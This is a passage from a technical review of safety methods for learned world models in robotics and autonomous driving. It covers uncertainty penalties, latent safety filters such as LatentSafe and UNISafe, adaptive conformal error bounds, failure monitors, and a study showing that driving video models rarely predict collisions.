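Built-in physics can also be wrong. A car can decelerate at roughly μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 metres per second, the stopping distance is about 16 metres if μ is 0.7 and 29 metres if μ is 0.4, as it can be on a wet road. A model with the right equation but the wrong friction could therefore predict that a car will stop in time when it won't. Rigid-body equations also leave out the bending of tyres and the flow of water under them. Researchers have begun to test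 conventional simulators for such errors. GAUGE, a benchmark cited in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026), measures the physical fidelity of both simulation engines and video world models.

Many dangerous predictions break no physical law. Zoox's software predicted that a car leaving a driveway would continue into the robotaxi's lane, but the car stopped. The laws of motion allowed either outcome, so a model built on those laws could have made the same mistake.

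## The case for treating the model's uncertainty as danger

A prediction that is "inaccurately confident", as Zoox's was in Las Vegas, gives a planner no reason to be careful. Some researchers accept that a world model will always make errors, and try to estimate where it is unreliable so that the machine can avoid those situations. They usually base the estimate on how much the networks in an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks, disagree. Liu and colleagues use this disagreement to decide where to collect data, whereas safety methods use it to decide what to avoid.

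### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied the idea to offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. If the model overrates an action that the recordings never show, no new experience will correct it. MOPO trains the policy inside the world model but changes the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

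The penalised reward is r − λu, where r is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u estimates how wrong the model's prediction of the next state may be, and λ sets how heavily that uncertainty is penalised. Suppose the predicted reward is 10 for overtaking a lorry and 6 for waiting behind it. The recordings contain few overtakes, so u is 3 for overtaking and 0.5 for waiting. If λ is 2, the penalised rewards are 4 for overtaking and 5 for waiting, so the policy waits.

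Yu and colleagues prove that, with a suitable u and λ, a policy's total reward in the penalised model never exceeds its real total reward. An error in one predicted state can change the estimated total by at most the size of the error times a constant c, which measures how strongly future reward can depend on the next state. Let γ be the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting λu at every step, with λ = γc, then removes at least as much as the model could have added by mistake. For any policy π, it follows that:

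real return of the learned policy ≥ real return of π − 2λ·εᵤ(π)

The last term, εᵤ(π), is the total discounted uncertainty of the states and actions that π visits in the model. The learned policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is reliable. Such policies should include the one that produced the recordings.

The proof assumes that u is at least as large as the true error for every state and action. Nobody can check this where there are no data, which is where u matters most. In practice, MOPO trains several networks that each predict an average next state and a spread around it, and uses the largest spread as u. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ for the developer to choose. If rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the λ in the proof can be 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the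 reward, which is almost the largest reward available in a step.

MOPO's estimate also mixes epistemic uncertainty with randomness in the environment, since a network should predict a wide spread for a random outcome. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says methods of this type now typically use ensemble disagreement, which is meant to measure only epistemic uncertainty.

MOPO scored higher than the unpenalised method it builds on in 11 of 12 standard simulated tests with walking and running robots. In another test, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, although in the recordings it was rewarded for running straight ahead. MOPO scored 2,531, the unpenalised method scored 14, and the best recorded run would have scored 2,312. So the penalty did not confine the policy to copying the recordings. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement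 Learning Work* (2025) later combined the same penalty with a different policy-training algorithm, for use on real robots.

A penalty is a weak safeguard because a large enough reward can outweigh it. If overtaking earned 12 instead of 10, its penalised reward would be 6, and the policy would overtake even though the uncertainty had not changed. Yu and colleagues see some benefit in this, because a policy can take a few risky steps and then return to states where uncertainty is low. They contrast the penalty with MOReL, a method from the same year that ends an imagined episode once uncertainty passes a fixed threshold. But a few risky steps may be enough to crash a car, and an uncertainty penalty can even increase collisions.

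### How a latent safety filter decides

A safety filter sets a limit that no reward can outweigh. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced LatentSafe, a filter that works in the latent space of a world model. It is meant to prevent failures that are easy for a person to see but hard to describe in equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag.

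The developer starts with the failure set F, which contains every state that counts as a failure. A margin function ℓ(z) is negative for latent states in this set and positive outside it:

F = {z : ℓ(z) < 0}

If the failure is a collision, the margin ℓ could be the distance to the obstacle. LatentSafe learns ℓ for spilled sweets from images that people have labelled as safe or failed.

The margin describes only the present. If a robot yanks up the closed end of the bag, there is a moment when no sweet has reached the table but nothing the robot does can prevent the spill. The Hamilton–Jacobi safety value V(z) covers such moments. It is the smallest margin that the machine will reach from z onwards if it acts as safely as possible, and it satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of one state through the value of the next:

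V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here z′ is the state the world model predicts after action a. The maximum selects the safest action, and the minimum keeps the value of the worst moment along the way. If the equation added up rewards instead, a good ending could cancel out a crash. If the model is right, a negative V means that failure is unavoidable.

A latent state can have hundreds of dimensions, too many for an exact solution. Nakamura and colleagues therefore train a network on the model's rollouts to approximate V, using a discounted version of the equation:

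V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

The discount factor γ ensures that the equation has a single solution, and E averages over the different futures that the model may generate.

In operation, a task policy proposes an action, and the world model predicts the next state ẑ′. If V(ẑ′) is above a small threshold δ, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise a safe policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest value. The task policy can be any program or a person with a remote control.

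### An optimistic prediction that delays braking

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian 19 metres ahead. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The margin is the clearance to the pedestrian in metres, and δ is 0.5. The task policy proposes holding speed for one more second. The filter calculates the value as if the car then braked as hard as it could.

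| Predicted state | Margin, correct model | Value, correct model | Margin, one error | Value, one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 second at constant speed | 9 | −1 | 9 | 1.5 |
| After 1 second of braking | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After 2 seconds of braking | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |

A margin of −1 means the car is one metre short of the distance it needs. The calculation runs from the bottom row up. In the bottom row the car has stopped, so the value equals the margin. In each row above, the value is the smaller of that row's margin and the value below it.

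With the correct model, the proposed action leads to a state with a value of −1. This is below the threshold, so the filter brakes at once and the car stops 9 metres short of the pedestrian. If the model makes one error, predicting that the pedestrian will step aside in the last second and leave 3 metres of clearance, the value rises to 1.5 and the filter lets the car hold its speed. A second later the car is 9 metres from the pedestrian and needs 10 metres to stop. Even if every prediction is now correct and the filter brakes fully, the car hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h. Cao and Bansal describe the same mechanism, in which an optimistic world model makes the value too high and delays the intervention.

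An accurate model can lead to the same decision if the outcome is random. Suppose it correctly predicts a 90% chance that the pedestrian will step aside and a 10% chance that they stay. The average value in the bottom row is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 2.6, and the value in the top row is still 1.5, so the car holds its speed. Nakamura and colleagues mention that developers could use the worst of several sampled futures instead of the average, which would make the filter more cautious.

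### LatentSafe's results

Nakamura and colleagues first tested LatentSafe on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The task is simple enough that they could calculate the true safety value and count the filter's errors. LatentSafe, working from images, misclassified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. They then ran its safe policy from 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, and it avoided a collision in 240 of them. A similar filter with access to the car's true position and motion avoided a collision in 246.

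In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. It knocked at least one over in 36% of 50 trials without the filter and in 20% with it, and successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28.

For the test with a real bag of Skittles, the researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 of deliberate pick-ups that spilled sweets. They then tested a policy that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out.

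The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer and contain sweets of different weights. The researchers suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar but the dynamics model could not predict how they would move. They conclude that the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict.

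### Treating disagreement as a failure

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a safety filter can miss a failure that its world model cannot predict. They trained a model of a simulated car on recordings in which the car never entered a certain forbidden region. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove in, it predicted that the car would teleport to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction would approve the action.

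Their filter, UNISafe, adds a second kind of failure. It estimates the model's epistemic uncertainty u for each predicted step and counts the step as a failure if u exceeds a threshold ε. The new margin is:

ℓ̃ = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

The constant κ converts uncertainty to the scale of the margin. In the pedestrian example, suppose u is 0.9 at the step where the model wrongly predicts that the pedestrian moves aside, ε is 0.5 and κ is 2. The margin for that step falls from 3 to −0.8. The value of the proposed action also falls to −0.8, and the filter brakes in time.

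To calculate u, Seo and colleagues train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state as a probability distribution. They use entropy, H, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

u = H(average of the K distributions) − average of the K entropies

Suppose every network predicts that a pedestrian is equally likely to go left or right. The average of their distributions is then no more spread out than each one, and u is zero. If half the networks confidently predict left and the other half confidently predict right, u is high. The measure is meant to respond to missing knowledge but not to randomness.

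The researchers set ε with held-out recordings. For each recording, they find a level that u exceeds in only a small share of steps, then choose ε so that few recordings have a level above it. This procedure, a form of conformal prediction, guarantees a limit on false alarms in situations like those in the training data. It does not guarantee that u will exceed ε in an unfamiliar situation, and the members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction.

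UNISafe's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold ε. With the simulated car and a forbidden region missing from the training data, it identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it identified to 43%, and lowering ε by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states it identified to 85%.

Another test of the filter used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each result covers 1,000 starting positions, and trials that ran out of time count as unfinished.

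| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe with MOPO's measure of u | 64% | 25% | 11% | 38.7% |
| UNISafe with the variance of the networks' average predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than LatentSafe, but it still failed in one trial in five and replaced five times as many of the robot's actions. Uncertainty did not make up for a lack of failure examples. A version that learned only from successful recordings, and so had to treat every failure as unfamiliar, failed in 28% of trials.

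In a test with a real robot arm and a Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. UNISafe allowed fewer collapses than LatentSafe. But they note that a world model can also be wrong in familiar situations, where the uncertainty estimate u is low. They also note that u, which they calculate with separate networks, may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

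### Confidence in generated video

Training several copies of a large video model is usually too expensive. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, add a single small network instead. It reads the video model's internal features and estimates, for each small piece of the compressed video, the probability q that the piece is accurate to within a chosen error. The training data show whether it really was accurate (y = 1) or not (y = 0), and the network learns by reducing a penalty called the Brier score:

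(q − y)²

This penalty is lowest on average when the stated probability q matches the actual frequency. If 70% of pieces of a certain kind are accurate, q = 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while claiming certainty with q = 1 gives 0.30.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, the parts of its output given 70% confidence are accurate about 70% of the time. On DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7.3 percentage points. Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 new sequences with a real robot arm under changed conditions, such as different lighting, unfamiliar objects or a towel attached to the gripper. The gap rose to only about 10 points. The method also produces a map that marks uncertain areas in red. When the model generated a nonexistent carrot in the robot's gripper, the map marked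 the area around it.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still miss most errors. If 90% of all pieces are accurate, a network that always outputs 90% is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the other 10%. Correlation with the actual error is a better test, and the results on it are weaker. The correlation was −0.37 for a version trained for one fixed error limit and −0.17 for a version that accepts any limit (−1 would be ideal). In a separate comparison, the method's confidence scores reached −0.36, while the variation among several videos generated by the same model had a correlation of 0.42 with the error. The variation was a slightly better guide, but measuring it requires generating every video several times.

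The calibration proof applies only to situations like those in the training data, so the result under changed conditions is encouraging but carries no guarantee. Mei and colleagues also did not test whether a planner or safety filter makes better decisions with these scores. A filter would still need a rule for turning a map of uncertain areas into a decision, because low confidence about a patch of sky matters much less than low confidence about the lane ahead.

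### The price of caution

An unfamiliar situation can be harmless. A filter that treats uncertainty as danger may stop a car because a bus is an unusual colour. In the table for the block-pulling robot, for example, the version of the filter with the fewest failures left 28% of trials unfinished and succeeded less often than the robot did with no filter.

Seo and colleagues attribute most of this caution to measuring the wrong thing. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty left only 8% of trials unfinished, with almost as few failures. They also argue that calibration keeps the threshold from being needlessly strict, and that more data would shrink the region the filter avoids. In the Jenga test, a person controlling the robot remotely could still tilt and move blocks freely as long as the movements were safe.

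Cao and Bansal found a bigger drawback in a more complicated simulation, in which a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they introduced mismatches between the world model and the simulation, such as delayed images, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters they compared, but it often stopped the robot from finishing. The uncertainty repeatedly crossed the threshold, the safe policy took over each time, and the arm stalled in unfamiliar states it could not recover from. Cao and Bansal suspect that ensembles disagree more often in tasks with many kinds of contact between objects. The arm did not stall in their real-world tests, because they replayed recorded actions. Seo and colleagues' 50 Jenga collapses were also replays, so it is unknown from that test whether the robot would have stalled while playing.

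Cao and Bansal point out that an unfinished task is less serious than a failure, because the robot is undamaged and can try again. This is convincing for an arm at a table, which can usually stop without danger, but less so for a car, because a needless stop in traffic can itself cause a crash. UNISafe also assumes that the machine starts in a safe and familiar state, and its safe policy steers back towards such states. If heavy snow makes the whole road unfamiliar, the car may have no familiar state within reach.

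## The case for checking predictions against what is observed

An uncertainty estimate prevents accidents only if it rises when the model is wrong. Some researchers doubt that it reliably does, because the networks that produce the estimate learn from the same data as the model. They would adjust how cautiously a machine acts according to the gap between what the model predicted and what the sensors then recorded.

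*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested Dreamer-type models on four simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run. It measured disagreement among five extra networks over 50-step rollouts. From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level for familiar ones, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The rollouts seemed to drift back towards situations common in training, where the networks agree. A driving model with this fault could start from a skid and predict normal driving a few steps later, with little disagreement. The rollouts also overestimated reward, but when the model received a new image at every step, its reward predictions were accurate and its position errors from unfamiliar starts shrank.

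The evidence for the drift is partly visual, and Berger and colleagues present it as an observation rather than a firm finding. UNISafe, the filter that counts high disagreement as a failure, is also partly protected because it looks for the worst step in a rollout and can still react to early disagreement. But disagreement does not always start high. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a planner in the CARLA driving simulator that avoided obstacles only when it received their true coordinates. The planner's ensemble disagreement scored 0.52 as a detector of obstacles, where 0.5 is chance.

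### Comparing each prediction with the next image

Cao and Bansal built a safety filter that measures the model's error after every step. The world model predicts the next latent state, ẑₜ. When the new image arrives, the encoder infers the latent state again, this time using the image, which gives zₜ. The latent prediction error is the distance between the two:

eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖

If a car on ice travels 1.5 metres when the model predicted 1 metre, the next image shows it half a metre past its predicted position, and eₜ should rise.

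The filter then needs a limit on how large an error to allow for in the next prediction. Ordinary conformal prediction, which sets UNISafe's threshold, would fix this limit once. Its guarantee requires the new data to be exchangeable with the old, meaning that every ordering of the combined data is equally likely. Successive moments in a drive do not meet this condition. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduces a method that keeps adjusting the limit instead. In a test on share prices, the method covered the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed setting failed to.

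In Cao and Bansal's version, the limit is a radius qₜ around the predicted state. A miss occurs when eₜ is larger than qₜ. The developer chooses a target share of misses, α, and the filter keeps a working level αₜ, which it updates after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is the step size. The filter sets the next radius so that roughly a fraction αₜ₊₁ of the errors recorded so far exceed it. A miss therefore lowers the working level and widens the radius, while a run of accurate predictions lets the radius shrink.

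Cao and Bansal set α to 0.2 and λ to 0.05, so a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and every other step raises it by 0.01. One miss in five steps leaves αₜ unchanged. Five misses in a row take it from 0.2 to zero, where the radius becomes infinite. A larger λ makes the filter react faster but the radius less stable. Gibbs and Candès set λ to 0.005, a tenth of Cao and Bansal's value.

### The worst case within the radius

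The filter next considers every latent state close enough to the prediction to be plausible. These states form the uncertainty set:

Uₜ₊₁ = {z : ‖z − ẑₜ₊₁‖ ≤ min(qₜ₊₁, q_max)}

The cap q_max is needed because a latent state far from the prediction may not correspond to any possible scene, and guarding against impossible scenes would make the filter too cautious. Within the set, the filter searches for the state with the lowest Hamilton–Jacobi safety value V, the number that indicates whether failure is still avoidable:

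V̄(ẑₜ₊₁) = min V(z), for z in Uₜ₊₁

The filter then compares this worst-case value, instead of the value of the predicted state, with its threshold δ.

Suppose δ is 0.15 and the predicted state has a safety value of 0.6. On a dry road, recent errors are small, the radius is 0.3 and the lowest value within it is 0.4, so the car proceeds. On ice, the radius grows to 1.5 and the set includes a state with a value of −0.2, so the safe policy takes over. A filter that used only the predicted state would let the car proceed both times.

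When the machine starts, it has recorded no errors, so the filter uses the full cap as its radius. Predictions also tend to be poor at this stage. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) likewise notes that scores based on a world model's surprise can be high in the first few steps because the model begins from an arbitrary internal state.

### A bound on misses, not collisions

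Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses approaches the target whatever the data look like. Once αₜ falls below zero, the radius is infinite and no further miss can occur, so misses can't stay ahead of the target for long. Over T steps, this gives:

share of misses ≤ α + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT)

With Cao and Bansal's settings, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.85/(0.05T), or 20% + 17/T.

This bound applies to the uncapped radius, so they need another one for the cap. For their simulated robot arm, they took 100 calibration recordings and found, for each, the level that 10% of its errors exceeded. They then set q_max so that about 95% of these levels fell below it. For a new recording that is exchangeable with the calibration set, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 10% of the errors exceed q_max. An error outside the capped radius must exceed either qₜ or q_max, so the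 two shares add up:

share of steps outside the radius ≤ 20% + 10% + 17/T, with at least 95% probability

For a run of 200 steps, the limit is 38.5%, or 77 steps. For runs of up to 24 steps, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. In their tests on a real robot arm, Cao and Bansal used looser calibration settings and only 30 recordings, which gives a limit of 45% + 17/T for a run of T steps that holds with 75% probability.

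These figures limit how often the prediction misses by more than the radius, not how often the machine crashes. All 77 misses could occur in the few seconds before a crash. Even a step without a miss may be dangerous, because V was learned from the world model's rollouts and could assign a high value to a state from which a crash is unavoidable. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the adaptive guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) introduced a variant that also bounds coverage over shorter periods, but Cao and Bansal use the original.

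The combined guarantee also depends on deployment conditions resembling those in the calibration recordings. If the recordings contain no ice and the road is icy, errors may exceed q_max far more than 10% of the time, and the cap stops the radius from growing to cover them. The filter itself can violate this assumption, because its safe policy may make recovery movements that the recordings do not contain.

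### The slippery car

Cao and Bansal compared the filters in their slippery zone, where the simulated car moves 1.5 times as fast as in the 1,500 training recordings. In their example drive, the car enters the zone at step 10. With UNISafe, ensemble disagreement stays below the alarm threshold until the car hits an obstacle. The car also crashes with LatentSafe, which does not adjust to errors. With Cao and Bansal's filter, the latent prediction error rises sharply as the car enters the zone, the radius widens, and the safe policy steers away in time.

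The test suits their method well, since the error is visible in the next image and the car still has room to turn.

### Why ACoFi's score missed the change

The car also crashed with ACoFi, a filter that uses adaptive conformal inference too. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, designed it to correct errors in the safety value rather than in the predicted state. A network Q estimates the safety value of taking action a in state z. After the machine acts, the filter uses the new image to calculate an updated estimate:

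R = (1 − γ)ℓ(zₜ) + γ min{ℓ(zₜ), V(zₜ₊₁)}

Here ℓ is the safety margin and γ is the discount factor. The filter's score is the amount by which the original estimate was too high:

score = max(Q(zₜ, aₜ) − R, 0)

A high score raises the safety value that the next action needs for approval. Although R uses a new observation, it evaluates it with the same learned value function as Q. If that function was trained on rollouts in which the car could always turn in time, both estimates can be wrong at the same time. Suppose Q was 2.0 before the car entered the slippery zone and R is 2.1 afterwards. The score is then zero, however far the car is from its predicted position. In Cao and Bansal's test, the score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the updated estimate was no lower than the original.

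ACoFi did better than a filter with a fixed threshold in Huriot and colleagues' own tests on a simulated task where a car drives to a series of goals past obstacles. Over 1,000 steps, the safety value was in the unsafe range for an average of 140 steps with the fixed threshold and 36 with ACoFi at α = 0.2. The car reached about 1.2 goals per run with either filter, compared with 5.9 without one.

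However, Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the learned safety value was too low, rather than when the car hit something. Their measure of success therefore has the same weakness as the score. Their formal guarantee, which they describe as "soft", also concerns the learned value. They tested altered dynamics in a simpler simulation, but the speed there varied randomly around the training speed, whereas in the slippery zone it was always higher than the training speed.

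### Tests with a robot arm

Cao and Bansal ran a larger comparison in their simulation of the arm, the globe and the vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 scripted recordings, 1,286 of which ended in failure. Without any added mismatch, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others. LatentSafe sometimes intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. When Cao and Bansal decoded the worst-case state from their own filter into an image, it showed the vase toppling, which explained why their filter intervened earlier.

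They then created mismatches by changing the length of a model step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, and by delaying the images by two or four steps. Under these conditions, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi. UNISafe failed even less often, but had the stalling problem described earlier. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished, because the task policy had not learned how to resume after an interruption.

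In the real-world tests, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a throw that landed outside counted as a failure. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each of four filters under each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. Under ordinary conditions, every filter prevented a substantial number of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter prevented many. UNISafe could respond because the violent movement was unlike anything in its training data.

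The difference was greatest when the images were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old, when Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best. UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold in the run they examined, probably because the old images still looked familiar. With only 20 failed recordings per condition, small differences between filters would mean little, but a twofold difference is harder to dismiss. Searching for the worst case raised the filter's computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 available.

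Delayed images also show that a large error can come from the sensor rather than the model. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, 2026) uses a mismatch to reject noisy or faulty sensor input and keep the machine working. A safety filter can respond cautiously in both cases, but a machine that has to keep moving has to determine whether the camera or the model is wrong.

### Monitors that raise an alarm

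A run-time failure monitor watches a machine and raises an alarm when something seems wrong, but does not choose a safer action. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, built one for a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. They trained a world model only on successful runs, so that failures would be unusual relative to its training data. They then compared two warning scores, the model's prediction error and its uncertainty, measured by the spread of its prediction.

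Uncertainty classified 92.0% of test runs correctly, compared with 87.9% for prediction error. Ward and colleagues suggest that a wide spread of predictions is a more consistent sign of an abnormal situation, because a single prediction can match the outcome by luck. In one run, uncertainty also rose before the robot dropped the cable, while the grippers were still visibly holding it. This result counts against relying on observed error alone, but it rests on only seven successful and nine failed test runs, and the difference in accuracy amounts to less than one run in 16.

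Ward and colleagues set the alarm threshold from successful runs, and so does *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026). Like UNISafe's threshold, a threshold set this way can limit false alarms but does not guarantee that the monitor will catch failures. Worn parts or a different operator can make the threshold wrong, and a harmless change in background colour may trigger an alarm.

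A robot can also fail without doing anything unusual. In *FARM*, Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy may remain confident while making no progress, so they trained a small network on labelled successes and failures to detect signs of failure in the internal state of an existing world model. On seven simulated tasks, the network gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one about 86% of the time.

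Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, used labelled runs to monitor much longer tasks, including simulated housework that took more than 8,500 steps on average. They averaged the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly passed, and their method scored 78%, compared with 64% for the best alternative. These scores use the alarm setting that worked best for each method, so the monitor might do worse on a robot in use. On a measure that does not depend on the setting, the lead was smaller, 0.76 to 0.72. Learning from labelled failures is also harder for cars than for robot arms, because developers can let an arm drop things thousands of times but can't let cars crash that often.

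### Errors that appear too late

An alarm or a wider radius helps only if there is still time to act. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee. In the earlier example, a car approaching a pedestrian at 15 metres per second had to begin braking within 0.45 seconds, after allowing for brake delay. At ten predictions per second, five misses in a row take half a second, which is too long. The radius may grow enough after one or two misses, depending on the errors recorded before.

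Some errors produce no early misses. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the pedestrian will step aside in the last second before the car arrives. Until then, the pedestrian stands still, as predicted, so each one-step prediction is accurate and the radius stays small. The prediction error first appears when the pedestrian fails to move, and by then the car may be too close to stop. If the ensemble disagrees about what the pedestrian will do, a penalty for uncertainty could work earlier, because it applies to the whole imagined future.

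The check is also not fully independent of the model, because the encoder infers the observed state from both the new image and the model's prediction. If the encoder leaves a pedestrian out of both the predicted and observed states, the distance between them can be small even though the road is not clear. A separate detector that works directly from the camera or laser data would not share this fault.

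Observed error and ensemble disagreement can each catch failures that the other misses. Disagreement can flag a violent throw before the arm carries it out, and observed error can reveal a slippery road even when the ensemble's members agree in their predictions. A filter could use both, but Cao and Bansal did not test one that does, and it might stall as often as UNISafe did.

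## Whether driving world models foresee collisions

The safety filters described so far check the world model's rollouts for upcoming failures, so they work only if the model can generate those failures. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a November 2026 preprint from Wisconsin, tests whether driving models can. It reports that two well-known models rarely predict a collision even half a second before a real one, while a model trained partly on accident videos usually does.

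The result is relevant to the dispute over whether gaps in the training data cause the failure. If they do, adding crashes to the data should mostly fix it. If the cause is instead that predicting video does not teach a model physics, the added crashes should help mainly with new crashes that resemble them.

### Why driving logs contain so few bad endings

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that passed some selection. Driving datasets have this bias because crashes are rare and nobody can safely stage them in large numbers. The drivers who record the data also prevent most crashes by braking or steering before a conflict gets worse. As a result, the recordings contain dangerous moments, but nearly all of them end without a crash.

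Suppose a fleet records 1,000 moments in which another car pulls out ahead. In 990 the driver brakes, and in the remaining ten the driver holds speed because the other car is clearly going to get out of the way. All 1,000 recordings end safely.

Only the ten cases show what happens when the driver holds speed. If a planner uses the model to predict what would happen without braking in one of the other 990, the model may wrongly predict the outcome seen in those ten.

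### The test on accident videos

The Wisconsin team took 100 scenes from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos. In each scene, the vehicle with the camera was involved in the crash. The team started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. For each prediction, the model received one camera frame and that vehicle's actual path, but no information about how anyone else would move. It then generated one 25-frame video, which people labelled as showing a collision or not.

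The team tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, and its own "neutral world model". The table compares their collision recall at the last start with their false collision rate on 50 calm clips from the same collection.

| Model | Collision recall, 0.5 seconds before impact | False collision rate, calm clips |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% |

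Vista and GEM had low recall at all four starts. A prediction two seconds ahead can fail because what will happen is still uncertain, but uncertainty is a much less plausible explanation at half a second, when the other vehicle is usually close and in view.

The labellers also recorded how each collision-free video at the last start avoided the crash:

- The ego vehicle left the path it was given, for example by slowing down or stopping. This was the most common way for both Vista and GEM.
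- The gap stopped closing, because the other vehicle moved in step with the ego vehicle or because the scene froze or degraded.
- The other road user changed speed or direction.
- The other road user faded out of the picture.

The first two together accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. In one scene, a van crossed the ego vehicle's path and the real drive ended in a side collision. The van vanished in Vista's prediction, and the ego vehicle stopped in GEM's. In another real drive, the ego vehicle ran into the car ahead. That car kept pace in Vista's prediction and accelerated away in GEM's.

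The team interprets all four as signs of an optimistic bias learned from safe recordings. The two largest groups also fit the simpler explanation that these models respond weakly to commands of any kind, as Arai and colleagues found for Vista, and Feng and Ao found for both models. If the ego vehicle stops when commanded to continue, the model has failed to follow the command, whether or not it is biased toward safe outcomes. A planner would approve the dangerous path in either case, but the remedy may differ, since training on crash videos does not necessarily make a model follow steering commands.

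### How the neutral world model learned from crashes

The neutral world model is a video diffusion model that starts from Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator. The team trained it on 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, of which 6,194 showed crashes. Because most driving is straight ahead, the team repeated clips that included turns five times. With those repeats, about 41% of the training examples were crashes. The accident videos had no record of the car's movement, so the team estimated each path from the footage.

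A crash often depends on a small part of the image. The usual training objective penalises errors equally everywhere, so a model can do well on road and sky while getting a pedestrian wrong. The team therefore gave each element of the compressed video a weight W:

loss = Σ W(ẑ − z)², where W = 1 + qĀ

Here ẑ is the model's value for the element and z is the true value. (The full loss also has a factor for the noise level.) The number q is 1 if the positions of other road users are available for that frame and 0 if not. To calculate Ā, the team draws boxes around the road users, encodes the drawing and an empty one, and squares the difference between the two codes, which gives large values where there is a road user. The team then scales these values separately for each channel of the code, so that their squares add up to 1 over the clip.

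Every element keeps a weight of at least 1, so the background still counts. The scaling weights each element of a small object more heavily than each element of a large one. If the boxes affected 625 of a channel's 64,000 elements equally, each of those elements would have a weight of 1.04. If they affected 10,000, the weight would be 1.01. Real boxes affect the code unevenly, so some elements get higher weights than these.

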